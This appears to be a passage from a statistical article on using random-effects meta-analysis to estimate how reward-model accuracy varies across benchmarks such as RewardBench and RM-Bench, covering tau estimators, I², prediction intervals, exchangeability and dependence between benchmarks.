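When the sampling variances are tiny, the weights are almost equal and the equation reduces to the ordinary variance, Σ(yₖ − μ̂)²/(k − 1), so REML agrees with the quick method here. The Paule-Mandel method uses the same weights, adjusts τ² until the weighted sum of squares equals k − 1, and gives nearly the same answer.

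| Method | τ for Skywork-Llama | Accuracy one τ either side of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| DerSimonian-Laird | 0.48 | 81% to 92% |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.67 | 78% to 93% |
| REML | 0.72 | 77% to 93% |
| Paule-Mandel | 0.72 | 77% to 93% |

If true log-odds follow a normal distribution, about two thirds of datasets fall within one τ of the mean. The ranges in the table are calculated as if the mean and τ were known exactly, so a proper interval for a new dataset has to be wider.

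Veroniki and colleagues recommend Paule-Mandel for both yes-or-no and continuous outcomes, and REML for continuous ones. *Individual participant data meta‐analysis of intervention studies with time‐to‐event outcomes* recommends REML or a two-step version of Paule-Mandel. *Evaluating the properties of the fragility index of meta-analyses* warns that REML sometimes fails to converge. REML can also underestimate τ² when data are sparse. Neither problem is likely to matter much with thousands of items per benchmark. Either method is a sensible default for reward models. A large gap between its result and the DerSimonian-Laird estimate is a sign that one or two big datasets are dominating the DerSimonian-Laird estimate.

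Published scores are often averages over subsets, which hide the variation between subsets whichever estimator is used. Skywork-Llama's 84.1% on RewardBench 2 is the mean of six domain scores that range from 66.2% on precise instruction following to 98.4% on staying focused on the question. Converted to log-odds (and treating the Ties score as an accuracy), those six scores have a standard deviation of 1.3, almost twice the standard deviation between benchmarks (τ = 0.72). This τ therefore describes benchmarks that are broad mixtures, and a dataset on a single narrow topic could easily be further from the mean. Multilevel models can estimate the variation between benchmarks and the variation within them separately.

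### Modeling the counts directly

The methods so far treat each dataset's log-odds as normally distributed with a known variance. The binomial-normal model instead uses the number of correct items, xₖ, out of nₖ:

xₖ ~ Binomial(nₖ, pₖ), with ln(pₖ/(1 − pₖ)) = μ + ζₖ and ζₖ ~ N(0, τ²).

This model can use a perfect score without adding 0.5 to the counts, because 42 right answers out of 42 have probability pₖ⁴². *Bivariate random-effects meta-analysis and the estimation of between-study correlation* advises against the normal approximation when some studies are small or proportions are close to 0 or 1.

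The drawback is that the software has to average the binomial probability numerically over all possible values of ζₖ, which is unknown. *Per-Patient Polyp Detection Rate of Colon Capsule Endoscopy*, a medical meta-analysis of studies with 10 to 4,878 participants each, did this by evaluating the probability at seven points for each study. It used the *metafor* package for R, which fits the model by ordinary maximum likelihood.

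The binomial part of the model would change little for the seven benchmarks. Skywork-Llama makes about 70 errors on JudgeBench, the smallest benchmark, and around 100 each on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which is enough for the normal approximation to work well. But switching from REML to maximum likelihood would lower τ from 0.72 to about 0.67, so the supposedly more exact model would probably give a worse estimate. Also, published percentages that average over subsets can't be converted into a true count of correct items.

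Statisticians disagree about how much the model helps in general. Nyaga and Arbyn (2024), in *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data*, call this family of models the natural and optimal choice for proportions. Bakbergenuly and Kulinskaya (2018), in *Meta-analysis of binary outcomes via generalized linear mixed models*, argued that the belief in its superiority rested on theory, with too few simulations to support it. *Random-effects meta-analysis via generalized linear mixed models* (2025) proposes a correction for meta-analyses with few studies and tests it with as few as five, but its simulated studies had only 15 to 150 participants, so the results may not apply to benchmarks. The binomial-normal model is most useful for small subsets, such as JudgeBench's coding questions, where perfect scores occur.

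### An interval for τ

An estimate of the variance between datasets is very uncertain when it comes from only seven datasets, however many items each one has. Veroniki and colleagues recommend the Q-profile method for computing a confidence interval for τ². The method recalculates Q with the weights 1/(vₖ + τ²) for many candidate values of τ². At the true τ², this Q follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The 95% interval includes every candidate whose Q falls in the middle 95% of that distribution, so for seven datasets Q must be between 1.24 and 14.45.

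For Skywork-Llama, the interval for τ runs from 0.46 to 1.61. At the lower end, accuracies one τ either side of the mean would be about 82% and 92%. At the upper end, they would be about 58% and 97%. The reward model's accuracy therefore varies between datasets, but the variation could be anywhere from moderate to extreme.

Adding items to each dataset would barely narrow the interval for τ. When sampling variance is negligible, the limits as multiples of the estimate depend only on the number of datasets. They are 0.64 and 2.2 for seven datasets, and would be 0.76 and 1.46 for 20. A research group with a fixed labeling budget would learn more about τ from many datasets of a few hundred items than from a few datasets of 10,000.

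The Q-profile interval is exact if the model's assumptions hold, but seven benchmarks are too few to confirm one of them, that the true effects are normally distributed. Simpler intervals that extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate of τ² need many studies, because variance estimates have a skewed distribution. Bayesian methods can narrow the interval by adding a prior on τ, and researchers have proposed such priors for medical outcomes. But with few studies the result depends heavily on the prior, and one derived from drug trials has no obvious relevance to reward models.

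### Why I² is uninformative for large benchmarks

Many meta-analyses report I², the share of the observed variation that sampling error does not account for:

I² = max{0, [Q − (k − 1)] / Q}.

For Skywork-Llama, I² is 99.4%, but it would be close to 100% even if accuracy varied very little between datasets. This is because I² is the share of the total variance that is due to differences between datasets rather than sampling error, and sampling error is tiny in large benchmarks. The table below shows approximate values of I² for a reward model with an average accuracy of 80% and datasets of equal size.

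| τ | Accuracy one τ either side of 80% | I² with 100 items | I² with 2,500 items | I² with 16,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 78% to 82% | 14% | 80% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 76% to 84% | 50% | 96% | 99.4% |
| 0.73 | 66% to 89% | 90% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

With 16,000 items per dataset, a typical difference of less than two points produces an I² of 96%. The *Cochrane Handbook*, a standard guide to medical reviews, gives 75% to 100% as a rough range for "considerable" heterogeneity, so almost any set of large benchmarks would get that label. *Reinterpreting I2 Thresholds* criticizes such categories for lacking a rationale that connects them to the type of outcome or the expected variability.

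Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, demonstrated the problem with data from 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. They simulated the same trials with more and more patients, keeping the true variation between trials constant. I² rose from 18.6% in the original data to 84.8% with 16 times the precision and 96.0% with 64 times, while the estimates of τ² ranged from 0.008 to 0.028 with no systematic trend. *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* points out the opposite error, that small trials can produce an I² of 0% however much their true effects differ.

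*In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (Jang, Park et al., 2026) measured how GPT-5.2's accuracy on science problems changed when the prompt included ten examples with answers but no worked solutions. It treated each of 12 tasks per subject as a study and used the DerSimonian-Laird method. I² was 91% for economics and 95% for geoscience, which suggests that the effect varied by similar amounts in the two subjects. The paper doesn't report τ, but the widths of its confidence intervals imply roughly 10 percentage points for economics and 21 for geoscience.

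The formula may have underestimated the variance between tasks in both economics and geoscience. The changes on individual tasks have standard deviations of 20 points in economics and 27 in geoscience, and sampling error explains only a small part of that. The formula gives the most weight to tasks on which the model was nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because they have little sampling variance, and scores on those tasks often changed little.

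*A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs, 2025) pooled 195 accuracies from 20 studies of programs that classify the sentiment of Twitter posts. Q was 518,042. About 71% of the variation was between studies and 29% was between results within the same study, so almost none was due to sampling error. The variance estimates are more informative when converted back to accuracies. The mean was 80%, and the range of true accuracies within one standard deviation of it was about 65% to 91%. The classifiers differed in design as well as in test data, so this range is not comparable to τ for a single reward model.

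τ should therefore be the main measure of variation in a report on reward models, along with its interval and a conversion to accuracy. "τ = 0.72 in log-odds" means little to most readers, while "typically between 77% and 93%" is easy to understand. I² can still show whether sampling error matters at all. If it were 30%, an analyst would know that larger datasets might change the picture.

### The influence of RewardBench

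With only seven datasets, a single one can determine the result. The usual check is to leave out each dataset in turn and recalculate. For Skywork-Llama, leaving out RewardBench reduces the standard deviation to 0.47, whereas leaving out any other dataset gives a value between 0.72 and 0.80. Leaving out RewardBench has an even larger effect for the other two reward models.

| Model | Log-odds SD, all seven | Log-odds SD, no RewardBench | SD in points, all seven | SD in points, no RewardBench |
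|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | 0.73 | 0.47 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen | 0.61 | 0.26 | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| INF-ORM | 0.83 | 0.25 | 10.6 | 5.2 |

With all seven benchmarks, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B looks like the least consistent of the three models. Without RewardBench, it looks slightly more consistent than Skywork-Qwen, and Skywork-Llama looks the least consistent, mainly because of its 92.8% on RM-Bench. The 95% intervals for INF-ORM's τ are 0.53 to 1.82 with RewardBench and 0.15 to 0.62 without it, so they barely overlap. Yet its I² only falls from 99.4% to 98.3%.

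A single τ also describes INF-ORM badly. The model scores between 64% and 77% on six benchmarks and 95% on RewardBench. Fitting a normal distribution to all seven scores puts the range within one τ of the mean at 59% to 88%. About one dataset in six should then fall below 59%, but the lowest score is 64.2%. Without RewardBench, the range is 65% to 75%, which matches the remaining scores much better.

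RewardBench stands out partly because it is saturated. Many models now score so high that their scores have little room to differ. Liu and colleagues found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, scores on other benchmarks didn't consistently improve. Log-odds exaggerate RewardBench's distance from the other benchmarks because they stretch the top of the scale. In the table above, leaving out RewardBench cuts INF-ORM's standard deviation by 70% in log-odds but by about half in percentage points.

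This stretching can make a better model look less consistent. Skywork-Llama's experimental version is more accurate on every benchmark, and the standard deviation of its scores is slightly lower in percentage points (6.5 compared with 6.8). In log-odds, its standard deviation is higher (0.88 compared with 0.73) because its scores on RewardBench and RM-Bench have risen into the steep part of the scale.

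Label errors also matter more when accuracy is near 100%. Suppose 1% of RewardBench's labels, about 30 pairs, were wrong and Skywork-Llama's preferences were right on all of them. Correcting those labels would raise its accuracy from 96.4% to 97.4% and its log-odds by 0.34, nearly half of τ. The usual standard error of 0.10 doesn't include this uncertainty.

There are good arguments for both keeping and dropping a saturated benchmark like RewardBench. Dropping it would understate the range of accuracies to expect if a developer's new dataset is also easy. But a developer is more likely to need a prediction for difficult prompts, and RewardBench provides little evidence about those.

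The worst option is to remove a benchmark because it raises the measured variation. Rücker and colleagues discuss a proposal to exclude outlying trials one by one until I² falls below a chosen level. Julian Higgins, one of the statisticians who introduced I², replied that removing a large trial close to the average can be the most efficient way to lower I². Similarly, for Skywork-Llama, leaving out PPE Preference lowers I² more than leaving out RewardBench does (to 98.3% compared with 99.2%), even though RewardBench has a much larger effect on τ.

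An analyst can avoid this by setting a rule before looking at the reward model in question, such as excluding any benchmark on which the median score of earlier models is above 90%. Among the eight older open models in Liu and colleagues' main table, the median is 93.5% on RewardBench and below 73% on every other benchmark, so the rule would remove only RewardBench. Even with such a rule, it's best to report both results, because a reader who saw only one would misjudge how much τ depends on a single benchmark. For INF-ORM, τ is 0.82 with RewardBench and 0.25 without it.

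## Prediction intervals for a domain not yet tested

For Skywork-Llama, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 78% to 93%, while the 95% prediction interval for a single new dataset is about 51% to 98%. Both are illustrative calculations from the scores Liu and colleagues reported, with τ estimated by REML.

### Deriving the interval

Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed a simple prediction interval for standard (non-Bayesian) meta-analysis. For a reward model, let θ_new be its true log-odds on a new dataset. Under the random-effects model, θ_new has mean μ and variance τ². We don't know μ, but we have an estimate of it, μ̂, with standard error SE. The new dataset played no part in producing the estimate, so the two errors are independent and their variances add:

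θ_new − μ̂ ~ N(0, τ² + SE²).

The interval is therefore

μ̂ ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where t is a multiplier that allows for having estimated τ² from few datasets. The confidence interval of the mean is μ̂ ± t × SE, which leaves out τ².

As the number of datasets grows, the confidence interval for μ shrinks toward zero width, but the prediction interval does not, because only the prediction interval adds τ² to SE². When every dataset has many items, SE² is roughly τ²/K for K datasets, so the variance under the square root in the prediction interval is roughly τ²(1 + 1/K), which approaches τ² as K grows. The following table shows how Skywork-Llama's intervals would change if researchers tested it on more datasets and the estimates of μ and τ stayed the same.

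| Datasets | Confidence interval of the mean | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 78% to 93% | 51% to 98% |
| 20 | 83% to 91% | 60% to 97% |
| 100 | 86% to 89% | 62% to 97% |
| Unlimited | 87% | 63% to 97% |

Most of the narrowing in the last column comes from the multiplier, which falls from 2.45 to 1.96 as τ becomes better known.

Higgins and colleagues use two sets of studies to show the danger of reporting only the mean. One is a real meta-analysis of eight trials of albumin, a blood protein given to critically ill patients, with no detectable variation between trials. The other is an artificial set of 80 studies whose results vary widely, built to have the same mean and standard error as the real one. The confidence intervals are therefore identical, but a doctor could rely on the average only in the first case.

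### Skywork-Llama's interval step by step

The log-odds from the seven datasets give μ̂ = 1.94, SE = 0.28 and τ = 0.72. With six degrees of freedom, t is 2.45.

For the confidence interval, 2.45 × 0.28 is about 0.67, so the limits are 1.26 and 2.61 in log-odds, or 78% and 93%. For the prediction interval, √(0.72² + 0.28²) is 0.77, and multiplying by 2.45 gives 1.89. The limits are 0.05 and 3.83, or 51% and 98%.

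The midpoint, 1.94, converts to an accuracy of 87%. Under the meta-analysis model this is the median, so half of all similar datasets would give a higher accuracy. The plain mean of the seven scores is slightly lower, at 85.8%, because accuracies can fall much further below 87% than they can rise above it. The confidence interval gives the plausible values for that median, the lowest of which is 78%. Accuracy on a single dataset can be lower than that, as it was on PPE Preference, where the reward model scored 77.3%.

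The prediction interval describes the true accuracy on a single new dataset. Its lower limit of 51% is close to guessing, but under the model there is only a 2.5% chance that the accuracy is below that limit. A small test set would measure true accuracy imprecisely, so to predict the score a developer would observe on a new dataset, we add that dataset's sampling variance under the square root. With 200 pairs, this reduces the lower limit from 51% to 49%.

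Leaving out RewardBench raises the lower limit for Skywork-Llama, even though the model does best on that benchmark, and the interval becomes 61% to 95%. A very high score increases τ, and because the normal distribution is symmetric in log-odds, a larger τ widens the interval equally in both directions on that scale. INF-ORM's interval is 27% to 96% with RewardBench and 54% to 83% without it. The 27% limit is implausible, because it would mean that the model usually preferred the worse response in a pair, and its lowest score on any of the seven benchmarks is 64.2%. That limit comes from the assumed shape of the distribution, not from any poor result.

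A developer choosing between two models can apply the same formula to the difference in their log-odds. If we treat the models' errors as independent, Skywork-Llama's lead over Skywork-Qwen has a 95% prediction interval from about 0 to 1.0. On a new dataset where Skywork-Qwen scored 80%, Skywork-Llama would probably score between 80% and 92%.

### Degrees of freedom and the Hartung-Knapp correction

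Statisticians disagree about the multiplier. Higgins and colleagues took it from a t distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom, as a compromise between earlier proposals of K − 4, K − 2 and K − 1 for the confidence interval of the mean. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls this choice an ad hoc modification. The R package *metafor* instead uses the normal distribution by default, according to *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026).

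| Multiplier | Value for 7 datasets | Confidence interval | Prediction interval | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.96 | 80% to 92% | 60% to 97% | 90% |
| t, K − 1 | 2.45 | 78% to 93% | 51% to 98% | 95% |
| t, K − 2 | 2.57 | 77% to 93% | 49% to 98% | 96% |

The last column shows how often the prediction interval would contain the new dataset's true accuracy if the true log-odds followed a normal distribution and sampling error were negligible. In that case, the seven results are draws from a normal distribution, and the exact prediction interval for the next draw uses K − 1 degrees of freedom. Large benchmarks come close to this case, so K − 1 is the natural choice for reward models. With small datasets, K − 2 would be safer.

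The Hartung-Knapp correction changes the standard error. The usual formula, SE² = 1/Σwₖ, relies entirely on the estimate of τ². Hartung and Knapp's version uses the observed scatter of the results:

SE² = Σ wₖ(yₖ − μ̂)² / [(K − 1) Σ wₖ].

For Skywork-Llama, the correction makes almost no difference with REML, since both formulas give a standard error of 0.28. It matters more with the DerSimonian-Laird estimate of τ, which is only 0.48. The usual standard error is then 0.18, and the correction raises it to 0.27. This fixes the confidence interval, but the prediction interval also uses the low τ² directly, so it is still too narrow, at 64% to 96%. A prediction interval therefore requires a good estimate of τ, with or without the correction.

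### Precedents in clinical prediction

Medical researchers face nearly the same problem with clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a disease. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* notes that these models often perform well on the data used to develop them but worse on new patients. Researchers therefore test a finished model on several groups of patients and pool the results.

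Their usual measure, the C-statistic, closely resembles pairwise accuracy. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, and guessing gives 0.5. Pairwise accuracy for a reward model compares two responses instead of two patients. The main difference is that the two responses answer the same prompt, whereas the C-statistic compares patients from across a whole study.

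The protocol in *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia* converts C-statistics to log-odds before pooling them, because a simulation study found that scale more suitable. It then applies the Hartung-Knapp correction and calculates a 95% prediction interval for performance in similar settings. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* does the same for three models of heart disease risk, analyzing men and women separately. It takes the prediction interval to indicate how well a model generalizes, but only to validation studies comparable to those already included.

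*External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes how Debray and colleagues tested a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot, in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. On average, the model predicted 1.02 times as many cases as doctors found, which is almost perfect, but the confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.79 to 1.32. With 1,897 cases in total, sampling error alone would have given an interval within about 4% of the estimate. The rest of the width comes from differences between the studies, so the model must have predicted far too many cases in some places and far too few in others.

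### The chance of reaching a required accuracy

Developers often have a minimum accuracy in mind, in which case a probability is more useful than a range. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* recommends reporting the proportion of comparable studies expected to show an effect large enough to matter. For a reward model, this is the probability that accuracy on a new dataset will exceed the minimum.

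Suppose the threshold is 70%, which is 0.85 in log-odds. Skywork-Llama's mean of 1.94 is 1.09 above it, and dividing by 0.77 gives 1.41. The chance that a t-distributed variable falls below 1.41 is 90% with K − 1 degrees of freedom and 89% with K − 2. The table gives results for other thresholds, using K − 1.

| Accuracy on the new dataset | All seven benchmarks | Without RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
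| Above 60% | 95% | 98% |
| Above 70% | 90% | 93% |
| Above 80% | 75% | 73% |
| Above 90% | 37% | 18% |

Leaving out RewardBench changes these chances much less than it changes the limits of the prediction interval, except near the top of the scale. It would change the decision of a developer who needs 90%, but not of one who needs at least 70%.

The probabilities are also estimates. If Skywork-Llama's estimated mean were exactly right but τ were at the lower end of its confidence interval (0.46), the model's accuracy would be above 70% on 99% of datasets. With τ at the upper end (1.61), it would be above 70% on only 75% of them.

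### Coverage with few datasets

Statisticians test prediction intervals by simulation. They choose a true μ and τ, generate a set of studies, calculate the interval, draw one more true effect, and check whether the interval contains it. A 95% interval should contain the new effect in 95% of repetitions.

Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2019), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated each of many settings 25,000 times. In one group of settings, modeled on medical trials, the original 95% interval of Higgins and colleagues contained the true effect in a new study only about 90% of the time. Coverage was lowest when true effects varied little compared with sampling error. When the variance of true effects (τ²) was ten times the average sampling variance and the studies were of similar size, all versions of the interval had coverage close to 95% with five or more studies.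 Partlett and Riley had earlier found much the same in *Random effects meta‐analysis* for intervals using REML with the Hartung-Knapp correction.

The results are encouraging for reward models because Skywork-Llama's τ² is about 80 times the average sampling variance, well within the range where the formula works. Nagashima and colleagues found poorer coverage when one study was much larger than the rest, and the largest benchmark here is more than 70 times the size of the smallest. But with REML the seven benchmarks get nearly equal weights, so the difference in size should matter little.

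A method whose prediction intervals contain 95% of true effects on average can still give a misleading interval in a single meta-analysis. Mátrai and colleagues simulated 3,024 scenarios and calculated the share of true effects that each interval contained. In a scenario with seven studies and an I² of 71%, between 20% and 50% of intervals, depending on the method, contained more than 99% of the true effects. The average share was still below 95% for most methods, because a minority of intervals were far too narrow. An interval is too narrow when the few available studies agree by chance, because the estimate of τ is then too low.

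The same thing happens when sampling error is negligible. With seven datasets, the typical K − 1 interval would contain about 98% of true accuracies, but about one interval in twenty would contain less than 80%. Nobody can tell from seven scores which kind they have, so it is wrong to say that 95% of new datasets will fall between 51% and 98%. The 95% is the method's long-run success rate over many reward models and many sets of benchmarks.

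Nagashima and colleagues propose an alternative for small meta-analyses. They replace the single estimate of τ² with a confidence distribution, which weights every possible value by how well it fits the observed Q. Their method draws thousands of values of τ² from this distribution. For each value, it recalculates the mean and standard error and generates a plausible new effect. The middle 95% of these effects form the interval. In simulations, the interval's average coverage stayed near 95% with as few as three studies. In three real meta-analyses, the interval was 11% to 31% wider than the original interval of Higgins and colleagues.

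This alternative helps less with large benchmarks, where the simple formula already works well. It also relies on Q, which gives RMB and PPE Preference most of the weight, so it would probably make poor use of the other five benchmarks. It would be more useful for a collection of small, similar-sized datasets, such as 100 pairs from each of several specialist fields.

### Intervals without a normal distribution

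The intervals for INF-ORM suggest that assuming a normal distribution can do harm, because a lower limit of 27% is hard to believe. Mátrai and colleagues found that skewed or two-peaked distributions barely changed average coverage, but that result describes many intervals together and doesn't make this limit more believable.

A prediction interval that assumes nothing about the distribution's shape is much wider. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at least 95% of any distribution lies within 4.47 standard deviations of its mean, as Higgins and colleagues point out. For Skywork-Llama this gives a range from just over 20% to 99%, even if we treat μ and τ as known exactly.

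A Bayesian analysis can replace the normal distribution with one that allows for occasional extreme studies, such as a t distribution. Higgins and colleagues compared the two using 14 studies of how easily people with eating disorders switch between tasks. The prediction interval for the difference from healthy people was −0.12 to 0.84 with the normal distribution and −0.16 to 0.89 with the t distribution. Changing the prior on τ² had a larger effect, narrowing the interval to −0.01 to 0.73.

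Conformal methods use only the order of the results. If eight datasets are exchangeable, the eighth score is equally likely to take any of the eight places in the ranking, so it has a one in eight chance of being the lowest and the same chance of being the highest. That leaves a 75% chance that Skywork-Llama's next score will fall between its lowest and highest so far, 77.3% and 96.4%. With seven datasets, 75% is the highest guaranteed coverage for an interval of this kind, and 95% coverage requires at least 39 datasets.

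Neuhof and Benjamini apply this idea to a model's rank. For each task, they compare every pair of models with a significance test and work out the best and worst rank each model could plausibly have. For each model, they then sort the lower limits across tasks and take one near the bottom, and sort the upper limits and take one near the top. If α₁ is the error rate allowed for the ranks within each task and α₂ is the rate allowed for variation between tasks, the interval contains the model's true rank on a new task with probability at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). For N tasks, α₂ has to be at least 2/(N + 1) to avoid trivial limits. With seven benchmarks and α₁ at 5%, the highest probability that a nontrivial interval can guarantee is therefore 70%.

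One evaluation of the method used 15 language models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. It built the intervals from 47 subjects and checked them on the other ten. With α₂ set to 50%, the guaranteed coverage was 45%, and the average coverage on the ten unseen subjects was at least that high for every model. A second evaluation used TabArena, which compares 44 prediction methods on 51 datasets of tabular data. TabArena's overall rating placed one version of the nearest-neighbor method above five other methods, but the rank intervals showed that every version of it was consistently among the worst.

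Unlike accuracies, ranks don't require a common scale, so results from a benchmark with four responses per prompt can be compared with results from one with pairs, and RewardBench's high scores have no special influence. Skywork-Llama ranks first among the three reward models on all seven benchmarks. If an eighth dataset is exchangeable with these seven, the chance that Skywork-Llama won't rank first on it is at most one in eight, whatever the distribution. But a rank doesn't show whether the best model is good enough to use.

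### Results for existing and new datasets in emotion classification

Piccolo and colleagues show how much a conclusion can change when researchers ask about new datasets. They compared five systems that needed no training on labeled examples with two encoders, smaller language models they trained to recognize emotions. All seven systems labeled social media texts as joy, sadness, anger or fear. The ten datasets covered five languages and had 12,633 test texts. The effect size was the difference between two systems in macro-F1, here the average of the F1 scores for the four emotions, with one point equal to 0.01.

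The paper uses two labels for its findings. A difference holds "on our datasets" if the average over the test sets is statistically significant. This test resampled texts within each dataset but kept the datasets fixed, so variation between datasets didn't add to the uncertainty. A difference is "generalisable to new datasets" if the mean of a random-effects meta-analysis is also significant. The meta-analysis used REML to estimate τ², the Hartung-Knapp correction with K − 1 degrees of freedom for the confidence interval, and K − 2 degrees of freedom for the prediction interval.

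Jev and Strands Decider 2B are two of the systems that needed no training, and tabularisai and XLM-EMO are the encoders.

| Comparison | Mean difference, points | Prediction interval | On these datasets | On new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev − tabularisai trained on another dataset | +15.5 | −1 to 32 | Better | Better |
| Jev − XLM-EMO trained on another dataset | +8.3 | −13 to 29 | Better | Unclear |
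| Strands − tabularisai trained on the same dataset | −4.8 | −18 to 10 | Worse | Unclear |
| Jev − tabularisai trained on the same dataset | −0.9 | −22 to 20 | Unclear | Unclear |

Readers can check the last row by hand. The paper gives a τ of 8.5 points, and the confidence interval implies a standard error of 2.8. With ten datasets, t is 2.31, so the prediction interval extends 2.31 × √(8.5² + 2.8²), or about 21 points, either side of the mean of −1.1. Although the average difference is only about one point, either system could win by 20 points on a new dataset.

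Four systems each beat both encoders when the encoders were trained on a different dataset. All eight differences were significant on the existing datasets, but only the four against tabularisai also met the stricter standard of significance in the meta-analysis.

Even the stricter label describes an average, and all eight prediction intervals include zero. "Generalisable" therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage on the next dataset, although a reversal looks unlikely for the comparisons with tabularisai. Random-effects tests have little power with eight or ten datasets, so failing the stricter test is weak evidence that an advantage will disappear. The researchers added the meta-analysis after seeing their first results, which makes it less convincing than a planned test.

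The study's design would apply directly to reward models. Published tables already support the "on our datasets" half, and the comparison of Skywork-Llama and Skywork-Qwen above is a small version of the other half.

### Are benchmarks exchangeable?

Nobody draws benchmarks at random, and there is no list of all possible benchmarks to sample from, so a critic can fairly ask what "a new dataset from the same population" means.

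Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that medical trials have the same problem, since researchers design each trial in light of earlier ones. They reply that the method doesn't require the studies to be a random sample, only a judgment that the true effects are exchangeable. This means that the joint probability of the effects stays the same however we shuffle the labels on the studies. The analyst has to defend this judgment for a stated population, and readers can reject it.

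Stating the population matters because the same data can support claims about different populations. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) first analyzed MMLU results by treating every combination of question, subject and prompt wording as a separate observation. Statistical tests then separated the 15 models clearly, but that analysis covers only the questions already in MMLU. When they instead treated the subjects as a sample of possible subjects, many models became indistinguishable, even though the average scores were the same.

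For Skywork-Llama, a defensible population might be "public preference benchmarks with a broad mix of prompts, built with similar methods." Even then, exchangeability is a shaky assumption, because anyone who knew the field could have guessed that RewardBench, the oldest and most saturated of the seven benchmarks, would produce the highest score. If a known feature predicts the result, Higgins and colleagues advise assuming exchangeability only among the differences that remain after accounting for that feature. For a new and deliberately difficult benchmark, the interval calculated without RewardBench is probably the better guide.

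The reply fails when a developer knows something about the new dataset that should change the forecast. For example, most people would expect a reward model to do worse on legal advice in Portuguese than on a broad mix of everyday prompts, so that dataset isn't exchangeable with the seven benchmarks. An interval based on averages over those broad benchmarks would be centered too high, and it would also be too narrow because the new dataset covers a single domain. The reply also fails if the existing benchmarks are a biased sample of the stated population, and no multiplier in the formula corrects for that.

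In *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used published meta-analyses to forecast the results of large replication projects with infants, which differed from the earlier studies. For babies' preference for the way adults speak to infants, the average effect was 0.67 in a meta-analysis of 34 studies and 0.35 in the replication across 67 laboratories. In a second project, on whether babies prefer helpful characters, 33 sites followed a shared protocol. None of the four forecasting models produced intervals with the intended coverage for that project, although two corrected for the selective publication of positive results and two allowed for differences between studies. Li and colleagues suggest that unmeasured factors caused much of the variation.

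For a domain like Portuguese legal advice, a small test is better than any forecast from existing benchmarks. If a reward model gets 80% of 300 labeled pairs right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on pairs of that kind is about 75% to 85%. That interval is less than a quarter as wide as Skywork-Llama's prediction interval, and it doesn't depend on whether legal advice resembles the seven benchmarks.

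## Datasets and models that are not independent

The prediction intervals for Skywork-Llama assume that the seven benchmarks are independent studies, but several take prompts from the same older tests, and some use the same language models to write or judge responses. The seven benchmarks may therefore contain less information than seven independent studies would. Many of the reward models on a leaderboard are also related to one another.

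### Shared prompts, responses and judges

The benchmark papers describe most of the overlap.

| Benchmark | Source of prompts | Source of responses and labels |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | AlpacaEval, MT-Bench, LLMBar, code and refusal tests | Existing tests, with labels checked by hand |
| RM-Bench | AlpacaEval, HumanEvalPack, MATH, XSTest, Do-Not-Answer, RewardBench's refusal data | Mostly GPT-4o, with human and automatic checks |
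| PPE Preference | Users of Chatbot Arena | 20 language models, with votes from 6,120 people |
| PPE Correctness | MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA, MBPP-Plus, IFEval | Four language models, with automatic checks |
| RMB | WildChat | Language models, with GPT-4 as judge |
| RewardBench 2 | About 70% from the WildChat project, the rest from CoCoNot or handwritten | 20 language models and some people, with different checks in each domain |
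| JudgeBench | Difficult existing tests, such as LiveCodeBench | Objectively correct answers |

RewardBench and RM-Bench have the closest link. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) takes its chat prompts from AlpacaEval, which *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* lists as a major source for RewardBench. It also takes some harmful prompts directly from RewardBench's refusal data. Malik and colleagues describe two more benchmarks that reuse RewardBench's prompts: ReWordBench, which adds typos and paraphrases, and M-RewardBench, which changes the language. Adding both to the seven datasets would bring the total to nine but add much less information than two independent datasets would.

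The other links are weaker. RM-Bench and PPE Correctness both use MATH, a set of competition problems. RMB and RewardBench 2 both draw on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, although RewardBench 2 uses unreleased ones. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Claude 3 Haiku wrote responses for both PPE benchmarks.

Suppose a reward model's true log-odds on any two benchmarks have a correlation of r, because benchmarks with common sources tend to be easy or hard for it together. By the same reasoning as the design effect for repeated comparisons, K benchmarks then give as much information about the mean as

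K / [1 + (K − 1)r]

independent ones. With an illustrative r of 0.2, seven benchmarks are worth 3.2. If only RewardBench and RM-Bench are related, with a correlation of 0.5, the seven are still worth 6.1.

Correlation also brings the results closer together, so their observed variance averages (1 − r)τ² instead of τ². If r is 0.2, a prediction interval for an unrelated benchmark should be about 20% wider than the standard formula gives. Skywork-Llama's interval would go from 51%–98% to about 42%–99%. But if the new benchmark were as correlated with the seven as they are with each other, the original interval would be right, because whatever shifts the seven results together would shift the new one too. Dependence therefore matters most to developers whose prompts have nothing in common with the old tests.

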